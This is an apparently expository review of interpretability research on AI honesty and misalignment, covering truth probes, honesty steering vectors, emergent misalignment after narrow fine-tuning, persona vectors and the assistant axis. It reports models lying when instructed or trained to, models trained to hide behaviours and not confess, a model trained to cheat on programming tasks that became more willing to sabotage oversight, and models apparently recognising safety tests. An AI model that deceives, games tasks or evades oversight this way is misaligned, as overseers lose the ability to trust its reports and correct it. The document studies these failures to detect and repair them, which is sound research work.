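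In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) had models choose their own answers. They asked the models whether statements were true, with an instruction to be honest, an instruction to be deceptive and answer incorrectly, or a neutral instruction that mentioned neither. Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly for about 97% of simple statements under the honest and neutral instructions, but only 10% under the deceptive one. Not every model followed the deceptive instruction, and Mistral 7B still answered correctly 92% of the time when given it.

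Linear probes could predict the instructed answer under all three instructions, with the highest accuracy around layer 14 of 32 in Llama. Long and colleagues suggest that the model keeps the facts intact and reverses its answer in later layers, though they say their probes can't prove this. The probes also may not have detected the truth at all, because each instruction had its own probe, and under the deceptive instruction the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth. That probe could therefore succeed either by detecting the truth and reversing it or by detecting the planned answer directly. One could test this by training a probe under the honest instruction and applying it unchanged under the deceptive one. Its outputs for the same statements would reverse if it detects the planned answer, but not if it detects the truth.

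Long's group also compared the sparse autoencoder features active under each instruction. The deceptive instruction changed them substantially, mainly in early to middle layers, while the honest and neutral ones gave similar results. Since including the word "honest" made so little difference, the change under the deceptive instruction probably reflects more than wording. It could still come from the task of answering incorrectly rather than from a change in how the model represents the facts.

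According to Poulis and colleagues, Schouten and colleagues found in 2025 that adding a premise before a statement can change whether a probe classifies the statement as true. This can happen even when nobody asks the model to lie. Whether it counts against the probe depends on what the probe is meant to detect. Suppose a prompt says "France moved its capital to Lyon last year" and then "Paris is the capital of France". The premise should not affect a probe for truth in the real world. It should affect a probe for the model's beliefs if the model has accepted it, and a probe for what is true within the text in any case.

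In the experiments on lying described so far, the models were prompted to lie, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) also tested 13 models that had learned to lie through training and whose written reasoning showed that they believed the opposite of what they said. On prompted lies, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, two kinds of activation probe and a classifier based on output probabilities all worked better in more capable models. All three did much worse on the trained liars. A judge that read the models' written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were visible there. The drop is consistent with the probes relying on the instruction to lie, but training a model to lie may also change how it represents truth. Cooney concludes that current lie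 detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

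## Does steering for honesty make a model more honest?

A model is *honest* when it says what it represents as true, and *accurate* when what it says is true. A model that represents the false statement "Humans have exactly five senses" as true is honest but inaccurate when it says so. An edit could improve either one without improving the other, so we need to know which one a test measures.

Ordinary question-answering benchmarks, such as TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions), measure accuracy, so a lie and an honest mistake get the same score.

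*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) introduced a test of honesty. The test asks a model several questions under normal conditions to establish what it believes, then puts it in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. The model counts as honest if its answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. Most leading models score well on truthfulness benchmarks but showed a substantial tendency to lie under this pressure.

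### The early results on TruthfulQA

Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention in 2023 and tested it mainly on TruthfulQA. Shifting the activations of selected attention heads in Alpaca, a Llama model fine-tuned to follow instructions, raised the model's share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%.

The doubled score may overstate the gain in honesty because TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a truthful answer, so a model can score higher by saying less. Li and colleagues noticed this problem and reported a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness as they increased the steering strength. They also used other TruthfulQA questions to find their directions, so the edit may have made Alpaca more cautious with trick questions, which is useful but narrower than honesty.

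The benchmark also doesn't show what Alpaca represented as true before the edit. If Alpaca had learned a misconception from its training text, it was honest when it repeated that misconception, and steering Alpaca to a better answer improved only its accuracy.

### Steering with truth directions

Ying and colleagues found directions that read truth in many kinds of statement and others that read it in only one kind. They then tested whether these directions affect what a model says. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 1,024 SimpleQA questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. For each question they computed

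$$\text{diff} = \log P(\text{correct answer}) - \log P(\text{wrong answer})$$

before and after adding a direction to the feed-forward output of layer 15. They tried 14 directions that each came from a single domain, and one general direction.

The single-domain directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are tiny. If a model choosing between two answers gives the correct one a probability of 80%, raising the difference by 0.05 increases that probability to 80.8%, and lowering the difference by 0.07 reduces it to 78.9%.

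The edits had the largest effect on questions where the model already gave the correct answer a much higher probability than the wrong one, and almost no effect where it gave the wrong answer a higher probability. So they changed the model's confidence without correcting its mistakes. The helpful directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but it raised the probability of the wrong answer more.

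Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with information about flattery, which doesn't help the model answer trivia questions. The direction for sycophantic lies did even more harm than the general one, which supports this explanation. They also suggest that if the general direction is just a sum of narrower ones, the model may never use it. It would then be useful for monitoring but not for steering.

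I would not put much weight on that second idea yet, because the test covers one model, one layer and one strength.

Ying and colleagues also report no comparison with random directions, which might shift a log-probability by 0.07 too. Their directions are probe weights, which steered much worse than differences of means in AXBENCH.

More importantly, this experiment gives the model no reason to lie. If the model is already trying to answer correctly, steering can change its accuracy on trivia but can hardly make it more honest.

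### Steering with a direction for honest behaviour

Herbster and colleagues looked for a direction in the model's behavior, rather than in the truth of statements, by comparing Llama-3.3-70B's honest and evasive replies to users who asked about a mistake it had made. The prompt describes the mistake, so a false or evasive reply is dishonest and can't be explained by ignorance.

On 112 new scenarios, a judge model gave the replies an average honesty score of 93 out of 100 when the prompt told the model to report truthfully, and 24 when it told the model to deflect. Steering with the direction raised the average under the deflection prompt from 24 to between 62 and 77, depending on the formula.

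Since these scenarios resemble the ones that produced the vector, the results in four other settings are more informative. In the first, MASK, steering to the target raised the share of honest answers from 53.6% to 81.2%, and mirrored steering raised it to 75.5%. Steering Qwen3.6-27B with its own vector raised its share from 63.2% to between 76% and 79%.

The second was Among Us, a game in which impostors hide among a crew and lie to avoid discovery. The researchers steered only the two impostors. The crew's win rate rose from 49% to 95% with steering to the target and to 80% with mirrored steering. But the crew could also have won more often because steering made the impostors play worse. Herbster and colleagues' own benchmarks show a large loss of ability with steering to the target, so the 80% is the safer figure. They dismiss this explanation because, they say, neither edit measurably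 reduces the model's abilities. Bluffing in a game also may not count as dishonesty, and *The MASK Benchmark* deliberately excludes games where players expect deception.

The third setting was AuditBench, a collection of models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour and not to confess it. An AI investigator tries to identify that behaviour. It succeeded in 42% to 44% of cases without steering, and in 83% to 91% when it could steer the model with the honesty vector.

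Finally, they fine-tuned Llama on risky financial data, which also made it misaligned on unrelated tasks. Its MASK score fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The honesty vector from the original model raised the score to 79.4% with steering to the target and 74.6% with mirrored steering. Its other behaviour recovered less. Fine-tuning had raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 41%, and steering for honesty lowered it only to between 21% and 24%.

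### What the edit costs

The highest honesty scores came with much lower scores on other measures. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares the steered model's answers to ordinary requests with the unsteered model's, so a score of 50% means steering did no harm.

| Test | No steering | Uniform addition | Steer to target | Steer to mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
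| Honesty score when told to deflect | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| Honest answers on MASK | 53.6% | 77.1% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 82.2% | about 69% | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 50% | about 9% | about 9% | about 42% |

Steering to the target damaged the model's abilities as much as uniform addition did, because ordinary text often falls near or below this model's honesty boundary. Mirrored steering kept most of those abilities and still produced most of the gain on MASK. A developer who wanted to leave the edit on would have to choose mirrored steering and should expect the 75.5% result.

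The damage from steering depends on the model. Steering Qwen to the honesty target lowered its MMLU score by less than one point. In five-turn conversations, all three edits kept the model honest, but uniform addition made it repeat itself the most.

### Is it honesty, or something close to it?

The vector might work by making the model ignore the instruction to lie. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens the model generated, not the prompt, the honesty score reached just 38 to 42, and between a quarter and a half of the improvement remained. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from changing how the model processes its instructions.

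In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) tested whether a direction found from instructed lies also works on lies that nobody asked for. Some prompts told Llama-3.1-70B to deceive the user, while others only described a situation in which deception would be advantageous. Luikham computed a direction from each kind of prompt and steered the model with each.

Steering with the direction from instructed lies also reduced uninstructed lies. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average score for leaving out important facts fell from 49.7 to 17.4, close to the 14.0 reached with the direction from uninstructed lies. The model rarely fabricated outright without an instruction, so Luikham looked only at the scenarios where it had. The direction from instructed lies made the model honest in 97% of them, and the direction from uninstructed lies in 86%. These percentages would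 fit 28 and 25 scenarios out of 29, a difference too small to show that either direction works better.

This is good evidence that such vectors do more than cancel an instruction, although it comes from one model and scenarios that another language model wrote. But random directions of the same strength also stopped 35% of the fabrications. A lie may be easier to disrupt than an honest answer. Herbster and colleagues report no random control, so we can't tell how much of their improvement a random direction of the same strength would have produced.

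Luikham's results also weaken one of Herbster's conclusions. Herbster and colleagues infer that the harmful fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction, because the original vector still worked afterward. But two quite different directions can both suppress lies. Luikham's best steering vectors came from the last token of the prompt, where the directions from the two kinds of lie had a cosine of only 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission at layer 35, just after the steered layers. A vector that still works is therefore weak evidence that the model's own direction has not moved.

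Another worry is that the vector may only make a model more willing to admit fault. In all of Herbster's training scenarios, the honest reply admits a mistake, so such a model would do well on similar scenarios, and perhaps on AuditBench. The results on MASK are evidence against this, since the gains there were largest for known facts and facts given in the prompt. But none of the tests checks whether a steered model denies a mistake it didn't make, as an honest model should.

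### Why did an earlier comparison favour other methods?

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, a comparison by Wang, Treutlein and colleagues which found that simple methods worked best. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the honesty rate from 27% to 65%, according to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary from the training site DAIR.AI. Steering had a much smaller effect, which Herbster and colleagues give as a 15% reduction in dishonesty, compared with 60% for their own vector on MASK.

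The same calculation makes the gap between steering and fine-tuning look smaller. Fine-tuning raised honesty from 27% to 65%, which removed about 52% of the dishonest answers, while mirrored steering with the newer vector removed about 47% of them on MASK. The tests and models differ, so these similar figures don't show that the two methods are equally good.

Herbster and colleagues attribute the earlier result mostly to worse contrast pairs and a poorly chosen layer. AuditBench provides the fairest check, because its creators had already tried an honesty vector on the same models. The investigator succeeded in only 35% to 39% of cases with that vector, slightly less often than with no steering at all. The newer vector more than doubled this success rate, so the choice of vector matters, but we can't tell whether the contrast pairs or the layer made the difference because both changed at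 once. The gating formula probably matters little for honesty itself, since adding the vector uniformly did about as well on MASK.

The models in Anthropic's comparison may also have been harder to correct. Some were trained to be dishonest, and Cooney points out that a model trained to claim the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. Cooney surveyed seven families of such models and found only limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly contradicting. If a model has come to believe what it says, steering for honesty should have no effect, though fine-tuning might still change its answer by changing the belief.

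Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, avoided this problem by using models that nobody had trained to lie for an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Two Qwen3 models often made false claims about these topics but sometimes answered correctly. This suggests that they had learned the facts, so a test of their accuracy on these topics can also serve as a test of honesty.

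On 90 such questions, Casademunt's group found that the most reliable methods were leaving out the usual chat formatting, adding examples of truthful answers to the prompt, and fine-tuning for honesty. Steering was not among them, and a vector from a larger dataset performed about as well as one from a single contrast pair. This is some evidence that steering needs more than better data, but the group steered at only two depths, halfway and three quarters of the way through the model, while Herbster's best layer in Llama was about a third of the way through.

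Steering worked better than asking for honesty when the prompt also told the model to be dishonest. In *Caught and Corrected*, a personal blog post, Glover describes a test in which the prompt told models to hide a problem no matter what. Adding a request to answer honestly produced honest replies at most 11% of the time, while steering produced them 77% to 99% of the time. Prompting may therefore fail where someone else has told the model to lie, though it is the obvious choice for a developer who controls the whole prompt.

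### Do the two 2026 results conflict?

Ying's group found that steering with a general truth direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while Herbster's group found that steering with a general honesty direction greatly increased honest answers. These results are compatible because the experiments differed. Ying's group derived its direction largely from true and false statements, and measured small changes in probability in an 8-billion-parameter model that was given no incentive to lie. Herbster's group derived its direction largely from honest and evasive replies, and measured the replies of a 70-billion-parameter model under pressure to deceive.

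The edits probably differed in strength too. Herbster's uniform edit moved activations by four times the gap between honest and dishonest replies. Ying and colleagues multiplied their directions by 2 but don't report how that compares with the gap between true and false statements.

The general direction did not improve accuracy in either study, and Herbster's edits all lowered Llama's MMLU score. We would expect this if the honesty vector changes whether the model reports its beliefs but doesn't change the beliefs themselves.

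A general direction for acting honestly could therefore exist without a general direction for the truth of statements. A model might represent geography, arithmetic and its own past mistakes in different ways, but still have one signal for whether to report or hide what it represents. Steering that signal toward reporting would make the model more honest about all three subjects, but the signal would not show whether a particular statement was true.

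To test this, researchers could compute both directions as differences of means and apply them to the same model, at the same layers and with equal strength, using random directions as a control. They would first ask the model questions neutrally to establish its beliefs, then ask the same questions with and without pressure to answer differently.

The most useful questions for distinguishing honesty from accuracy would be those the model gets wrong. Suppose it believes that humans have exactly five senses, and a company instructs it in the prompt to say that there are more. Answering "five" would then be honest but inaccurate. A vector for honesty should bring back that answer, while a vector that merely favours textbook facts should not.

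If the honesty vector restored the model's beliefs under pressure and changed little without it, while the truth vector did not restore them, the model would have a usable direction for acting honestly that is separate from the truth of statements. If both vectors restored the beliefs, Ying's result was probably weak because the test gave the model nothing to be dishonest about. Luikham's experiment comes closest so far, but it compared two kinds of lie and did not include a direction for the truth of statements.

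## Is there a direction for alignment or for misalignment?

An AI system is *aligned*, roughly, when it acts as the people it serves would want. This requires honesty, harmlessness, obedience to legitimate instructions, and restraint, which means not taking more power or going further than anyone has authorised. If one direction controlled all four, a developer could monitor that direction during use and repair a badly trained model with a single vector. Researchers have mostly looked for a direction for misalignment instead, because they can create misaligned models on purpose and compare them with normal ones.

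### Can fit to people's aims have a direction?

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) defines alignment for AI agents that operate computers. An action is aligned if it serves the user's instruction and not someone else's, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and plausibly helps with the task. An aligned action may still be slow or fail. The same action, such as deleting a folder, can be aligned if the user asked for it and misaligned if the agent took the instruction from a web page it was reading.

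Other definitions also refer to something outside the model. *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* defines alignment by the values and expectations of society, so a system can achieve its goal and still be misaligned. *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) calls helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty "context-less" values and argues that alignment also depends on a model's purpose and audience. The review *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) counts 25 papers that treat alignment as how well a model fits particular users, intents or contexts.

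Alignment in this sense is a relation between what a model does and what people want. If the user's wishes change and the model's activations don't, an aligned action can become misaligned. No direction inside the model can therefore be alignment itself. At most, a direction could represent the model's judgement of whether an action is what people want.

Alignment depends on the world outside the model, but so does truth, and Ying and colleagues still found broad truth directions. So a model that tracks what the user wants and has permitted could well have a direction for "the user would not want this". But the model's judgement could be wrong, and steering with that direction would make the model follow its own idea of alignment more closely.

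The parts of alignment can also conflict. If a company tells a model to hide a product fault from a customer, the model can't be both obedient to the company and honest with the customer. Steering the model along a mixture of the four traits would favour whichever trait had the most weight, whether or not it should take priority in that case.

### What is emergent misalignment?

Most of the experiments rely on an accidental discovery. In early 2025, a group led by Jan Betley and Owain Evans fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. This is *emergent misalignment*, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad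 examples.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers to a set of selected questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. This suggests that the effect depends more on the apparent intent behind the code than on the code itself.

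Other groups got similar results with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. The usual test has eight open questions, and a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes nonsense.

If training a model to give bad medical advice can also make it praise tyranny, the two behaviours probably have something in common inside the model. A shared direction would be the simplest explanation.

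### Different bad data, similar directions

In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the main evidence for a shared direction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice until it gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time. At each of its 48 layers, they subtracted the mean activation for aligned answers from the mean for misaligned answers. They then added these vectors, one layer at a time, to the original chat model, which had not been fine-tuned on the bad advice. This caused misalignment at layers 12 to 31, with up to 50% of answers misaligned in the middle layers.

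They also tested ablation, using directions taken from a medical model lightly fine-tuned with nine small added matrices. They removed those directions from that model and from a second model, which was fine-tuned much more heavily on dangerous sports advice, with 336 added matrices.

| Fine-tuned model | What they removed | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 9 added matrices | A separate direction for each layer | 11.25% | 0% |
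| Medical, 9 added matrices | One direction | 11.25% | 1% |
| Sports, 336 added matrices | One direction from the medical model | 20.2% | 4.5% |

The last row is the best evidence for a general direction, because the vector came from different data and a different kind of fine-tuning.

A third test gave mixed results. They trained a model with a single added matrix, simple enough to act as a steering vector whose strength varies from token to token. This learned vector had a cosine of just 0.04 with the difference of means at the same layer, although both caused misalignment. Removing the difference-of-means direction from the learned vector reduced misalignment by 30%. Removing the same direction from the residual stream reduced it by 76% when they edited that one layer and by 98% when they edited every layer. The two vectors' effects on later activations were also more alike than the vectors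 themselves, with a cosine of 0.42. So the direction isn't unique, but the different vectors seem to lead to some of the same later computation.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for that shared computation in three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, each fine-tuned on one kind of advice (medical, financial or sports). They ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the original model towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. When they replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with the original model's outputs, misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical version, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. When they instead replaced randomly chosen heads in the same layers, the rates were 33.5%, 55.3%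 and 42.6%.

Some of the overlap may come from the method, because all three directions were derived from the same pairs of answers, which the medical version generated. The drop in misaligned answers is harder to attribute to the method, though the test had only nine prompts.

### A vector from one example

A steering vector can cause emergent misalignment in a model that has not been fine-tuned. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found this across model families and sizes, using vectors computed by subtracting the original model's activations from those of a fine-tuned model.

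A steering vector trained on a single example can cause misaligned answers. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Jacob Dunefsky trained vectors directly on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, each to make the model continue one program with one specific piece of malicious code. Dunefsky then added the vectors while the model answered Betley's eight questions. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model mentioned surveillance in none of 100 answers without steering and in 27 of 100 with one of the vectors.

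A researcher therefore needs very little information to find a vector that works. But the four vectors, each for a different kind of malicious code, had cosines of 0.22 to 0.37 with one another. These values are far above chance in 5,120 dimensions, but much lower than one would expect if all four vectors estimated the same direction. A fifth vector, trained to make the model say it wanted to kill all humans, had cosines of about 0.1 with the others.

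Greater strength also made the effect narrower. At low strengths, the bad answers about ruling the world involved things like suppressing dissent, but at high strengths the model talked mostly about hacking, which the vector had been trained to produce. Dunefsky tentatively suggests that weak steering adds only the part of the vector that makes sense in the conversation, its general badness, while strong steering overrides the conversation. If so, each vector combines a general part with a specific one, and researchers can't isolate the general part by increasing the strength.

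### Does the direction hold for other kinds of bad data?

The medical, financial and sports datasets all contain bad advice in the same format, in which a user asks for advice in ordinary prose and the assistant gives it. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether this shared format explains the similar directions. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, close to what Soligo and colleagues had found, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04.

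They also rewrote the medical advice as computer code, keeping the content the same. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the directions from the original and rewritten data had a cosine similarity of only 0.46. Across their models and datasets, changing the format roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers.

In an ablation test, the Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time before any direction was removed. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, while removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that no single direction accounts for all kinds of emergent misalignment.

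The increase may have another cause. Marshall and colleagues pointed out that a projection of zero is not always neutral. If the medical model's activations normally lie far towards the aligned end of the insecure-code direction, setting their projection to zero would move them towards misalignment, and the two models could still share the direction. Setting the projection to the original model's average instead would test this. The low cosines are still evidence against a shared direction, though the ordinary cosine can mislead, as it did for truth probes.

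An unfinished 2025 study of Llama-3.1-8B reached a similar conclusion by comparing steering vectors from six fine-tuned models. Two of the models were trained on bad medical advice, and the other four on one each of risky finance, dangerous sports, profanity and malicious data. The two medical vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85, and the finance and sports vectors had one of 0.75. But the average medical vector was at 100 degrees to the average of the profanity and malicious vectors, so the two were nearly perpendicular, pointing slightly away from each other. The two groups shared only 5.6% of their variance.

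That figure is the square of 0.236, the length that remains when a unit vector from one group is projected onto the space spanned by the other. Two random directions in that space would leave about 0.02, so the groups are somewhat related. But they point in slightly opposite directions, so the overlap isn't evidence of a common core of misalignment. The profanity model is also a doubtful example of misalignment, because it swore at users but mostly stayed helpful.

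The same study tried each laboratory's vectors on the other's models. The profanity and malicious vectors were 57–64% as effective as intended on the finance, sports and medical models, but vectors from those models were only 12–15% effective on the profanity and malicious models. A single shared direction should work about equally well both ways, and completely separate mechanisms should not transfer at all, so the result fits neither explanation well.

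A low-budget replication tested how much of the effect one vector can reproduce. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the original insecure code, one layer at a time, and training only layer 21 or only layer 41 caused clear misalignment. It then averaged the change that training caused in that layer's activations and added this average to the original model's activations. The steered model gave similar misaligned answers, but matching the fine-tuned model's level of misalignment required multiplying the vector by 20 to 150, which made the text less coherent. One fixed vector therefore reproduced only part of what a single trained layer had learned, although the replication tested only four layers and one way of computing the vector.

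The change also appears to depend on the prompt. Li and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how far 822 prompts were from the training data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations recorded before fine-tuning predict how aligned the answers will be afterwards. A fixed vector shifts the activations for every prompt by the same amount, so it can explain this pattern only if some prompts are much more sensitive to that shift than others.

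### Does it hold across model families?

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned small models from four families on insecure code. For each model, Syed computed a direction by subtracting the original's average activation from the fine-tuned version's on the same 115 prompts. At the last layer, the two versions' activations could be distinguished along this direction with 99.6% accuracy in all four families.

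Syed measured misalignment as *code spillover*, the number of answers that contained code when the user had not asked for any. The table gives this number out of 115 answers.

| Model | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, direction subtracted | Original | Original, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 | 32 | 4 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 83 | 32 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 49 | 28 | 4 | 4 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 55 | 17 | 4 | 4 |

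Random directions of the same size had almost no effect in three of the model families. In Gemma, the result depended on which random direction Syed drew. Subtracting the direction removed much of the unwanted code, but adding it to the original models produced almost none, so the direction does not fully capture the cause of the behaviour.

Syed then used a linear map to convert each model's direction into the other models' activation spaces. Six of the twelve pairings reduced spillover, by 13 to 46 answers. But for all six, at least one control, usually a random direction, did about as well. So Syed found a usable direction in most of the models, but no evidence that the families share one.

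These results concern misalignment only indirectly. A model that adds code to a recipe is malfunctioning, but it isn't malicious or deceptive. The 99.6% figure measures how well the direction separates a fine-tuned model from the original, not bad answers from good ones. To control for this, Syed used a model fine-tuned on secure code, which showed no separation and an effect of exactly zero. This result is odd because training on any data should shift the activations a little, and someone should repeat the control.

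### Several ways to be misaligned

Models with similar overall rates of misalignment can behave very differently. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. The rise in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

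The toxic persona feature is not the only candidate for a misalignment direction, because nine other features could also steer misalignment, many of them related to sarcasm or fiction. Each feature produced a different mix of behaviours. The toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but not state more falsehoods, while a satire feature could make it state more falsehoods. Every fine-tuned model also had its own mix, and none matched the mix from any single feature. The ten features were more similar to one another than random features are, so they may share a common component.

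Research on refusal followed the same pattern. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal depends mainly on one direction. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found one dominant direction and several smaller ones.

### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

The toxic persona suggests that fine-tuning makes the model play a bad character. Language models learn to imitate many kinds of people from their training text, including villains who would both give bad medical advice and want to rule the world. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, computed *persona vectors* for traits of such characters. They prompted a model to show a trait, then to suppress it, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they studied evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and the vectors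 both predict and control how narrow fine-tuning changes a model's personality. Adding the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning can also keep the model from acquiring that trait, because the weights then don't need to shift towards it to fit the training data.

Li and colleagues dispute that emergent misalignment amounts to adopting an evil persona. When they told four models to be evil, the models were about as evil on prompts far from the insecure-code data as on prompts close to it, with an average correlation of −0.08 between evil and distance. The fine-tuned models were less evil on more distant prompts, with a correlation of −0.75. But the models differed widely. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 for the evil prompt and −0.65 for fine-tuning, so the two looked the same in that model.

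In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each character. The characters differed most in how much they resembled the model's ordinary assistant persona. The *assistant axis* is the average activation of the ordinary assistant minus the average over the characters. Base models already have a similar axis, and steering them towards the assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants.

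A model's position on the axis partly predicts its later behaviour. Lu's group asked a model to play a character, then made a harmful request. The further the model's first answer was from the assistant end, the more often its second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 (15% to 27% of the variation). Models also drifted away from the assistant end during long conversations about their own nature or with emotionally vulnerable users, but hardly at all when helping with code.

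To control the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum projection on the axis, near the assistant's typical value, and raised any activation that fell below it. They applied this *activation capping*, which uses the same formula as Herbster and colleagues' steer-to-target edit, at 8 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. It reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that use role-play to get around a model's safeguards, without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

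However, the axis measures how far a character is from the assistant, not how good that character is. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, although the demon gives more harmful answers. Capping works because the developers had already trained the assistant to behave fairly well. If they had trained it to flatter users, the same edit would keep it flattering them. Lu and colleagues doubt that a single linear direction captures everything about the assistant.

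### Is the opposite of misalignment alignment?

Steering a model away from a direction that causes misbehaviour does not necessarily make it aligned, because other misbehaviour may depend on a different direction. Suppose that activations have two coordinates, one for malice and one for disregard of permission. A fine-tuned model at (4, 1) gives cruel answers, and ablating the malice direction moves it to (0, 1), where it passes the usual test. Another model, at (0, 4), deletes files without asking, and the same ablation does not change its position.

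Real persona vectors are narrow in this way. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines the evil persona as seeking to make humans suffer "out of malice and hatred". A model without malice can still flatter, make things up or exceed its instructions, so sycophancy and hallucination need their own vectors. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorted evil text into harm as a means to an end, revenge for wounded pride, harm in the name of an ideal, and cruelty for pleasure. Revenge and idealistic harm were rare in the text, so a vector based on it may provide little information about a model that does harm because it thinks it is right. Sycophancy may also have more than one form. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found two clusters of it, and detectors trained on one worked poorly on the other.

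A steering vector can also suppress a bad behaviour without being its opposite. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered two models with vectors for characters such as a sceptic or a judge. The best of these reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a vector made for that purpose in one model and 98% as much in the other, despite having low cosine similarity with that vector.

Soligo and colleagues used ablation to bring a model damaged by fine-tuning most of the way back to its earlier behaviour. The original model already passed the test, so the experiment can't show whether the same edit would make an ordinary model more honest, obedient or restrained. Steering along other directions can also repair part of the damage. Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector, for example, roughly halved the misaligned answers of a model trained on risky financial advice. Because behaviours are entangled, subtracting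 a misalignment vector from an ordinary model could create new faults.

A low misalignment score is weak evidence of alignment. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on programming problems. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, yet it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature was also more active in this model, so a direction can sometimes reveal a problem that the test misses. But they had found that feature by studying openly malicious models, and a different fault might not activate it.

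Repairs can also hide misalignment instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied three common remedies: diluting the bad data with good data, training on good examples afterwards, and prompting the model for the bad behaviour during training, so that it does not learn that behaviour as a general habit. All three could produce models that passed the standard questions but were broadly misaligned when a prompt resembled the original bad data. The paper did not test steering, so a model repaired by ablation would also need to be tested with prompts that resemble its training data.

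## What do AI developers learn by steering their models during safety tests?

A model may behave well in a safety test because it has recognised the test. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, could not rule out that this partly explained the low rate of deception in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The problem was worse with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo did not expect to learn much about that model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

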